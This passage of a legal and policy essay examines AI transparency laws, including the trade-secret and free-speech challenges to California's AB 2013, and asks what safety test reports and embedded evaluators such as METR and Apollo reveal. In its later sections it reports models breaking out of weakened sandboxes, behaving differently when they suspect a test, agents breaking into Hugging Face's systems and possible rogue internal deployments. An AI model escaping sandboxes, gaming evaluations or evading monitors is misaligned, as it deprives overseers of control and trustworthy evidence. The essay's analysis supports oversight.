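The station's owner lost, partly because it could keep using the building as before. A rule that fails this test is called a regulatory taking. No factor has a fixed weight, so results are hard to predict.

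Some actions, called per se takings, are takings regardless of these factors. Seizing land to build a road is the standard example. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court extended the category to a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, because the rule took away the farms' right to keep people out.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) applies *Cedar Point* to trade secrets. The right to exclude others is essentially all that the owner of a secret has, so a law that ends it should be a per se taking. This is a neat argument, but Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which anyone has won on it. In a typical seizure the government or somebody else gets the property, whereas a published trade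 secret ceases to exist. Another obstacle is *Monsanto* itself, where the Court used the *Penn Central* approach.

### Tobacco ingredients and drug prices

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is probably the best precedent for a developer that wants to resist disclosure. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each brand's added ingredients in descending order of quantity. State officials could publish the lists if they had a scientific basis for thinking that publication could reduce risks to public health. The companies already gave the federal government a list of ingredients, but it did not show which ingredients were in each brand.

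The full bench of the First Circuit, a federal appeal court in Boston, upheld a ruling against the law, though the judges in the majority did not agree on all the reasons. The lead opinion applied *Penn Central* and found that the factors favoured the companies. Publishing the lists would have made the brands much easier to reverse engineer, the companies had good reason to expect their formulas to stay secret, and Massachusetts had shown only that publication might do some good. The state argued that the companies had accepted the condition by choosing to sell there, much as Monsanto had by registering its pesticides. The lead opinion rejected this because permission to keep selling a lawful product was not a comparable benefit.

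The ingredient list in *Reilly*, which covered a single brand and was in order of quantity, is much closer to a recipe than a statement that a model was trained on "public web data" is. *Reilly* is therefore a better guide to how courts would treat a law requiring firms to disclose training recipes than to how they will treat AB 2013.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeal court that covers California, was less sympathetic to drug companies. An Oregon law makes them explain large price rises on drugs that cost $100 or more a month. The state may not publish anything that qualifies as a trade secret unless the public interest requires it. Judge Koh (2025) wrote in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* that companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and that the state had never published one. The industry's trade association, PhRMA,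 argued that any use of the public interest exception would be a taking.

The court used the *Penn Central* factors and found that none supported PhRMA. According to inversecondemnation, a blog on takings law, the court was not convinced that disclosure would make the secrets totally useless, and it gave weight to how heavily the government regulates the drug industry. Judge Bea disagreed with his colleagues about free speech but agreed with them on the takings claim. Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public interest exception, so nobody could reasonably have expected absolute protection.

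PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear *Stolfi*. One question in its petition is whether firms in highly regulated industries lack any reasonable expectations about their trade secrets (PhRMA, 2026). On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views (Moreno, 2026). xAI filed a brief supporting PhRMA, but it could also distinguish its own situation from *Stolfi*, because AI was hardly a highly regulated industry in 2023 and AB 2013 has no procedure for marking information as confidential.

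### xAI's trade secrets claim

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It made three claims: that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, that it compels speech, and that it is too vague. In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

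xAI's best argument is that a competitor can learn a lot from a partial list of sources. Its motion gives the example of legal data. Many developers would think of using the courts' own websites, but some also use less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia. A rival that saw an unfamiliar source on xAI's list could collect the same data within days, without knowing anything else about how xAI trains its models. xAI says the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods would give away similar clues.

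On expectations, xAI points out that it began developing models in spring 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. The law also covers systems released since January 2022. xAI adds that consumers care about how well a model performs and would gain little from the information, so its competitors would benefit most. *Monsanto* weakens this last point, because the pesticide law in that case served a public use even though it helped competitors.

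California's best response is that AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary and that xAI has not named a secret the summary would reveal. Hattingh gives the example of a developer with an unusual way of filtering its data, which can disclose that it filters the data without revealing its method. He also lists several reasons the public might want the information. For example, the dates of the training data show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and the sources help researchers judge the risk that somebody planted material in the data to make the model misbehave.

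Hattingh replies that states have long required companies to disclose information such as the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware. AI regulation was only beginning in 2023, and he argues that xAI could not reasonably have expected that no more would follow.

xAI also weakened its own claim by posting a summary that, it says, reveals no trade secrets. If that summary is sufficient, AB 2013 has taken nothing from xAI. The claim succeeds only if California demands more detail, and in its motion xAI described this as a risk rather than something the state had done.

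Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes his view that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But he found the pleading too general and abstract to show that xAI was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes a similar criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals".

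A judge needs to know roughly what a secret is to decide whether a summary would destroy it. Naming xAI's sources might destroy the secret if it is that xAI uses one obscure archive, but might do no harm if the secret is the proportion in which xAI mixes well-known sources. xAI could probably fix this problem by describing its secret in a sealed document, which courts often allow. The decision therefore leaves open whether AB 2013 could take a developer's property.

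### Compelled speech

When the government makes a company publish information, it also regulates the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use, two of which are named after Supreme Court cases.

| Test | When it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass. |
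| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass. |

xAI argued for strict scrutiny. It said California wanted to influence what models say by exposing data that the state considers biased. Judge Bernal disagreed. In the extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he traced the language about bias to a labour group that supported the bill, and found nothing in the law itself about steering models' answers. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. A customer might want to know, for instance, whether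 a model had learned from certain medical data.

The judge then chose the *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet. He was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to. Later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the state asked for more than it needed.

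The vagueness claim also failed for now. Judge Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" is not very clear by itself, but the law follows the phrase with a list of topics. xAI also used the word "dataset" in its own complaint, apparently without difficulty.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required large social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court sided with X (formerly Twitter). It suggested that California could make companies disclose their existing policies, but these reports also made them take positions on politically charged subjects. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose where their data came from and when they collected them, which they can do without taking a political position.

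The distinction between facts and opinions could be a bigger problem for safety frameworks. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another case, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. The court objected that businesses had to give opinions about what was harmful. SB 53 also requires judgement, because a developer has to explain how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous. Hattingh expects SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer than AB 2013 from takings claims, because they deal with catastrophic risks and let developers withhold trade secrets. The two laws may well be in a weaker position on free speech.

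A later ruling on climate disclosure fits the same pattern fairly well. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, which depend much more on estimates and judgement.

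Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring firms to publish facts. Requiring a firm to publish test results, such as how often its model helped with disguised requests about poisons, is safer than requiring it to say how serious the risk is that the model will help a poisoner.

### The appeal

xAI appealed, and Judge Bernal paused his own proceedings. Popular AI reports that xAI's reply brief repeats the argument about partial lists. California's brief describes the summaries as factual product information that helps people compare systems and see where their biases or limitations might come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California. As Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains, it wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

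At the Ninth Circuit argument on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is difficult for California because almost any fact about a product could interest some customer. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech Law*, says that xAI made the same point in its Supreme Court brief in the Oregon case. California could reply that *Central Hudson* already limits this power, since the state must show a substantial interest and may not demand more than it needs.

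The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a win for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

### Disclosure in exchange for a benefit

Patent law mostly avoids these problems because applicants choose to disclose their inventions in exchange for a patent. Legislators could likewise offer AI developers a benefit in return for disclosure. Under *Monsanto*, such an exchange is not a taking if the firm knows the terms in advance, the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and the firm submits its information voluntarily to get the benefit.

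Courts disagree about whether permission to sell a product is a benefit in this sense. Hattingh notes that California can defend AB 2013 as a condition of entering its market. That defense is weaker for systems released before the law existed, because their developers can't now decide not to release them. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) also weakened the argument. The federal government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and argued that they had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court replied that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides.

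A state that defended mandatory disclosure as a condition of market access would therefore have to persuade a court that a frontier model is more like a pesticide than a raisin. That would be difficult if the model mainly drafts emails, but much easier if it can give expert help with a chemical weapon.

| Benefit | Would the exchange count as voluntary? | Would it be large enough? |
|---|---|---|
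| Access to the market | Doubtful for ordinary products | Yes, for most developers |
| Registration, with approval before sale | Probably, if the model is dangerous enough to justify it | Yes, for most developers |
| Safe harbour from some liability | Very probably, because a developer can decline and face ordinary lawsuits | For safety results, perhaps; for training recipes, probably not |
| Government contracts | Usually | Only for developers that want the government's business |

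A safe harbour protects a firm from some lawsuits if it meets certain conditions, such as publishing its test results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a court will order it to pay $10 billion, and a safe harbour would halve that amount. The protection is worth about $50 million a year on average (1 per cent of $5 billion). In return, the developer would publish its refusal rates if doing so cost it $5 million a year in lost business, but not a training recipe whose secrecy earns it $1 billion a year.

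These numbers are invented, but real ones would probably lead to a similar result. Developers already decline to patent their training methods, so only a very valuable benefit would persuade them to disclose their recipes. A safe harbour that large would leave many injured people without compensation and give developers less reason to be careful. It would also be worth most to the developers whose models are most likely to cause harm. Legislators who wanted to offer a safe harbour would need to require good safety practices as well as disclosure.

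Pesticide law suggests a smaller benefit that would suit safety research. A developer that published a new test or safeguard could receive payments from competitors that relied on it to meet their own legal duties. The developer would recover some of its costs but, unlike a patent holder, could not stop competitors from using the method.

Under all these options, the exchange is clearly voluntary if a developer loses very little by refusing, but then the developers with the most to hide will refuse. If refusing would put a developer out of business, nearly all of them will disclose, but courts are more likely to treat the rule as compulsion. Pesticide registration survived this problem because the state already had good reason to control the product.

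### How exemptions now affect later laws

Hattingh warns that the rules states adopt now will help determine which expectations are reasonable. Once developers have planned around secrecy, regulators will find it harder to change the rules. The middle period in *Monsanto* is an example. Congress promised in 1972 to protect trade secrets, and it still had to honour that promise after it changed its mind.

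The redaction rules in SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois could have a similar effect. A developer might spend five years improving a testing method while the law lets it redact the details. If the state then ordered it to publish the method, the developer could cite those rules as evidence that it reasonably expected secrecy. Its case would be weaker than Monsanto's, because permission to redact details from one document is not a promise that no other law will require their disclosure. But its case would be stronger than xAI's, because xAI has no AI-specific rule to rely on.

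Legislators could largely prevent this by including a sentence stating that the state may later require disclosure in the public interest. Judge Bea's opinion in *Stolfi* suggests that such a reservation can defeat a takings claim even if the state has never used it. Legislators could also apply new duties only to models that developers begin training after the law passes. Frontier models have short commercial lives, so the older ones would soon matter less. A developer might still complain that its new models use methods it developed under the old rules.

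### The European Union

European law has no close equivalent to the American takings cases on trade secrets. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive expressly leaves in place any law that requires firms to disclose trade secrets, to the public or to authorities, for reasons of public interest. Firms can still rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property, the freedom to run a business and freedom of expression. Courts then mainly ask whether the interference is proportionate to its purpose, so arguing that a rule requires unnecessary disclosure would serve a developer better than arguing that the state must pay compensation.

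European courts also expect firms to show specifically how disclosure would harm them. In *PTC Therapeutics v. European Medicines Agency* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the agency from releasing a report on a clinical trial. The EU's Court of Justice refused to presume that the whole report was confidential, and the company lost because it had not shown how releasing particular passages would harm it. xAI had much the same difficulty in California. Under the EU's AI Act, however, most of the sensitive information about models goes to regulators, who must keep it confidential. Developers have much weaker grounds to object, in Europe or the United States, when their secrets are not made public.

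## Disclosure for rebuilding a model and disclosure for checking its safety

Developers object most strongly to publishing whatever would help a competitor build the same model. Contrary to Premise 6, the public mostly needs different information to judge whether the model is safe. Patent disclosure serves replication by letting a reader rebuild the invention, whereas AI safety rules are meant to serve scrutiny by letting a reader check what a developer says about its model.

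### Two imagined disclosures

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each sell a model that is supposed to refuse requests for help with poisons. Alder publishes all the code, data and settings it used to train its model, but no safety tests. Birch publishes all its safety tests, including the requests, answers, grading and failures, but nothing about how it trained its model.

A competitor would much rather have Alder's disclosure than Birch's, because with enough chips it could build a similar model. A health ministry that wanted to know whether Alder's model helps poisoners would learn very little from the same documents. It would have to pay for a training run, which might cost many millions of dollars, and then test the result itself. That would also be a different model from Alder's, and two runs of the same recipe can behave differently, as the 100 copies of BERT did. The ministry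 could read in Birch's documents how often Birch's model had helped, and could check by sending the model some of the same requests.

Alder's disclosure would easily satisfy a patent examiner, but Birch's would fail because nothing in it explains how to make a language model. Premise 6 is therefore false as stated.

The two kinds of disclosure do overlap somewhat. If Birch had trained its model on the same requests it later used as a test, the model might refuse all of those and still help with similar ones. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and complains more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report results on alignment benchmarks without letting outsiders tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. To find out, an outsider would need to know whether the training data contained the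 test questions or close copies, and what kinds of behaviour the developer rewarded, but not the data mixture, the learning rate or the software that coordinates the chips. Checking safety therefore requires disclosing a small part of the training recipe, which a law could specify.

### The comparison with medicines

Medicine uses separate documents for the two purposes. A drug patent explains how to make a compound, while a trial report describes who took it and what happened to them.

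Merck's patent on the painkiller Vioxx described how to make the drug but not its effect on the heart, which nobody had measured yet. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, 20 people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking an older painkiller. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a later trial also found more heart attacks and strokes. A doctor could have used the trial reports to decide whether to prescribe Vioxx without knowing how to make it.

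The 2000 article counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks, and the journal's editors later criticised its authors for leaving out the other three. Since 2007, American law has required companies to register many drug trials on a public website and post the results there, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. An AI law could similarly require developers to list their main safety tests before running them, so that readers would notice if a result never appeared.

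The comparison with medicine is less helpful on how to run the tests. Bommasani and colleagues contrast medicine, which can rely on randomised trials, with AI, which does not yet have a rigorous science of evaluation. Drug manufacturers also sell the compound they tested, whereas a developer may retrain a model after testing it. A pill's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A report on an AI safety test therefore has to cover some things that a drug company can leave out.

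### What an outsider needs to judge one figure

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives a typical safety result. Anthropic tested its new model in a sandbox (a closed test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

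A reader first needs to know the number of scenarios to interpret the 3.1 per cent, which could mean one failure in 32 or 31 in 1,000. With 32 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 16 per cent, while with 1,000 it is probably between 2 and 4.5 per cent. In either case, the difference from Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 39 per cent is too large to be.

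Small samples are a problem in published safety claims. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from automated research as very low, reasoning that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model. In its original review, METR (2026) found the claim inadequately supported and criticised the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the framing of the survey. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree.

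The choice of scenarios matters as much as the number. If half the scenarios contained no credentials worth taking, the rate in the other half would be 6.2 per cent. The reader also needs to know how the failures were spread. If a model always breaks out in the same three situations out of a hundred, it has a specific fault that the developer may be able to find. Occasional breakouts that can happen in any situation are harder to fix.

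Someone who wants a model to misbehave will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 96 per cent. The developer should therefore also state in the report how many times it ran each scenario and how hard it tried to draw out the behaviour with different prompts or extra training.

Developers often use another model to decide which runs count as failures. If that model missed half of the failures, the true rate would be 6.2 per cent. A reader therefore needs the grading rules and the results of a human check on a sample of runs.

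The hardest problem is that the model may suspect a test. If it did so in 90 per cent of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of those, its failure rate in the remaining 10 per cent would be 31 per cent. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. That was a different test, so its figure cannot be combined with those above, but readers need to know how often the model suspected a test and how it behaved when it did not.

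Finally, the test may not reflect how the product is used. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, giving the model more opportunity to break out than it would normally have in use. But customers may give the model different instructions and access to far more systems, or the developer may train it further before release.

| What the reader needs | Would it help a rival? | Could publication do other harm? |
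|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios and runs | No | No |
| How the developer chose the scenarios | Slightly | Very little |
| The scenarios themselves | Yes, because they are expensive to write and useful for training | Yes, because later models may learn them |
| Amount of effort spent on drawing out the behaviour | No | No |
| The prompts that succeeded | Somewhat | Yes, if attackers can reuse them |
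| Grading rules and error rate | Slightly | A little, if models learn to satisfy the grader |
| How often the model suspected a test, and its behaviour when it did not | No | Very little |
| Differences between the tested and released versions | Slightly | Only if the details help attackers evade safeguards |

None of the information in the table is a training recipe, and most of it would be of little use to a rival. The main exceptions are the scenarios and the successful prompts.

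### A standard modelled on enablement

A counterpart to enablement for safety reports would require enough detail for a skilled evaluator with access to the model to rerun the test without undue experimentation and get a comparable result.

Comparable results can still differ by chance. If the developer found 31 failures in 1,000 scenarios, an evaluator who ran 1,000 new scenarios of the same kind should usually find a rate between about 1.6 and 4.6 per cent. A much higher rate would mean that the developer had left out something important, or that its model had learned the original scenarios without learning to behave well in general, and the public would want to know about either problem.

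The evaluator doesn't need the original scenarios for this. The developer could explain how it wrote them, publish a few dozen examples and keep the rest private. This would protect the most valuable item in the table while letting outsiders check the result.

The principle in *Amgen* that a broader patent claim requires more disclosure also applies to safety claims. A developer that tested only coding tasks could say that its model rarely leaves a sandbox while writing code. To say the same about all its agents' work, it would have to test a fair range of that work.

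The standard would have to be stricter than enablement in some ways. It would cover actual results, including failures, whereas a patent may rely on experiments that nobody has run. The evaluator would also need access to the exact version the developer tested, which may no longer be on sale. Depositing the weights is one way to provide that access.

The standard has a serious limitation, because a test can be easy to repeat and still be bad. If every scenario were too easy, every evaluator would get the same reassuring score. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, makes a related point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) by listing evaluators' expertise alongside repeatable tests and access. Someone still has to judge whether the test measures the right thing, and publishing the method at least lets people debate that.

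Meeting the standard would also require more openness than most evaluators show. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and Cotra thinks its report put careful readers in nearly as good a position to interpret the evidence as METR itself. But the report did not include METR's prompts or code. That omission may be acceptable for an investigation of a single incident, which others can't easily rerun, but a developer reporting a failure rate should have to disclose more.

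### The dangers of publishing everything

Publication can do harm even if the developer has nothing to hide. The clearest danger comes from publishing a model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters, and can often train away its refusals for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. If the model can give expert help with a chemical weapon, publishing its weights makes that help available to anyone with enough chips to run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

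A training recipe is less immediately dangerous because using it takes far more computing power. But it could help a government or a well-funded company build a model with the same abilities and none of the safeguards.

Tests can lose their value once they are public. Developers collect much of their training data from the internet, so published test questions may end up in a later model's training data by accident. A developer that wants a better score could also train on them deliberately. Some tests are dangerous to publish because the answer key to a question about making a poison contains the correct answer.

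Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, weigh such risks for models that developers use for their own research. They want developers to disclose facts about these models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, such as what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They acknowledge that details of safeguards could help adversaries, or a misaligned model, bypass them. Disclosing the share of computing power that a company devotes to its internal models could also reveal its strategy and push rivals to speed up.

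They propose publishing high-level or redacted summaries, some after a short delay, and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Sorting the information item by item makes sense, but such summaries would mostly fail the rerun standard. For example, an evaluator who reads only that a developer has "stress tested" its monitoring would not know what to repeat. The table above suggests that developers could safely publish more than this about most tests.

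### The reply from computer security

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the debate about secrecy in computer security back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system being used". Most computer security specialists now reject "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system mainly by keeping how it works secret.

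Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system makes it harder to attack. But nobody can build a perfect system, and a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. Secrecy keeps honest outsiders from finding the flaw, while a determined attacker may find it anyway. It also keeps other designers from learning to avoid the same mistake.

Researchers who find a flaw usually handle the danger of publishing it through coordinated disclosure. They tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. This depends on somebody looking for flaws and on the company fixing them promptly. Hall and colleagues note that even open source software is safer only when both happen.

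There is good evidence that outsiders find faults that AI developers miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened. But these testers had confidential access, so their success is stronger evidence for outside scrutiny than for publication.

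Kerckhoffs's principle also doesn't require publishing everything. A good cipher can stay secure after publication because its users keep a separate key secret and can change it if it leaks. Safety tests can work in much the same way. A developer can publish its method for writing test scenarios, keep the scenarios themselves secret, and write new ones by the same method if they leak. A test that becomes worthless once its method is known was probably not very good.

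The comparison also holds fairly well for monitoring systems, because a developer can usually repair them after someone finds a flaw. It is weaker for the model itself, because retraining takes longer than correcting a line of software and may not completely remove the fault. A developer may therefore need a longer delay before publication.

The security argument for disclosure fails for dangerous abilities. If a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon, that knowledge is accurate, and no software update will make it stop working once the weights are public. The principles Hall and colleagues describe are consistent with this limit, since they leave room for keeping some details secret. The security debate therefore supports publishing test methods and results, and eventually most faults, but not the weights of a dangerous model.

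### Confidential inspection

Evaluators need some information that is too sensitive to publish, and developers have begun to show part of it to outsiders in confidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot share everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access".

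EconoTimes reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them equipment and a workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research and Transluce, which both study how AI models misbehave, give their own accounts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

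| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but publishes findings as it goes |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
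| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with no results on internal-only models in public |

OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information. For Apollo Research, these redactions can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

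OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out disclosure periods that let the company ask an assessor to delay publication. As in computer security, a delay can give the developer time to fix a fault, but it can also postpone bad news until after a product launch.

Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publicly report what OpenAI refused.

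### What inspectors learned and what they could publish

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much confidential access can add to public disclosure. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it considered it plausible that it had passed a factor of 2. METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

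METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That second conclusion would have been hard to reach from the public report alone.

METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of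 analysing the data on the main benchmark gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Because the range is so wide, much depends on which analysis is right, and outsiders are poorly placed to argue about that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. This is better than leaving out the evidence without saying so, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

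Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. One reason is that legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share safety methods in private, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents. Another is that scientists outside the industry have less to gain from fast development and may judge the risks differently. Publishing the evidence also lets others judge the evaluators and makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator.

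Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators focus instead on publicly reporting whether a developer's specific safety claims are true. Evaluators could do that while revealing less of the evidence. Cotra objects that companies' current claims are too vague to confirm or refute. The rerun standard would help because a developer would have to state a definite result for a definite test.

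### Inspection and public disclosure compared

Public documents can reach readers who are independent of the developer, including its harshest critics, but the developer writes the documents and chooses what to include. Embedded assessors can examine evidence beyond those documents, but only with the developer's permission.

METR and Transluce took no payment for this work, although the developers supplied free computing. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

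Money is only part of the problem. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it as an auditor. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

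These objections are strong reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, since it has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. Still, an evaluator that expects to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was lenient when the evidence is secret.

Inspection can reveal much that an outsider could not learn by rerunning all of Birch's published tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses some of the worst risks. Developers use models internally long before release, and the Hugging Face break-in arose at a much earlier stage of development than outsiders normally test. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where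 it runs a model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* illustrates the difference. Using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's control. It thought the agents could not yet make these deployments hard to shut down. No published system card could have supported a judgement across four competing companies.

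But OpenAI's terms reduce this advantage. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it may not publish the results, even though Apollo Research sees some of the most severe risks in internal use.

Sharing secrets with more organisations also creates more places to steal them from. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. A regulator that held full training recipes from every developer would be a much more attractive target, which is another reason for it to collect only what it needs for scrutiny.

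The two approaches differ most in who can act on what they reveal. Researchers, customers, journalists, legislators and courts can use a published failure rate. A confidential finding helps mainly the developer, which may be the only party able to fix the problem quickly. After reviewing the February risk report, for instance, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In another review, METR (2026) had an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

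The assessors can do little if the developer does not want to act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are backed by a government agency that can give orders. METR cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company, but the agreement does not provide for sharing them with any regulator.

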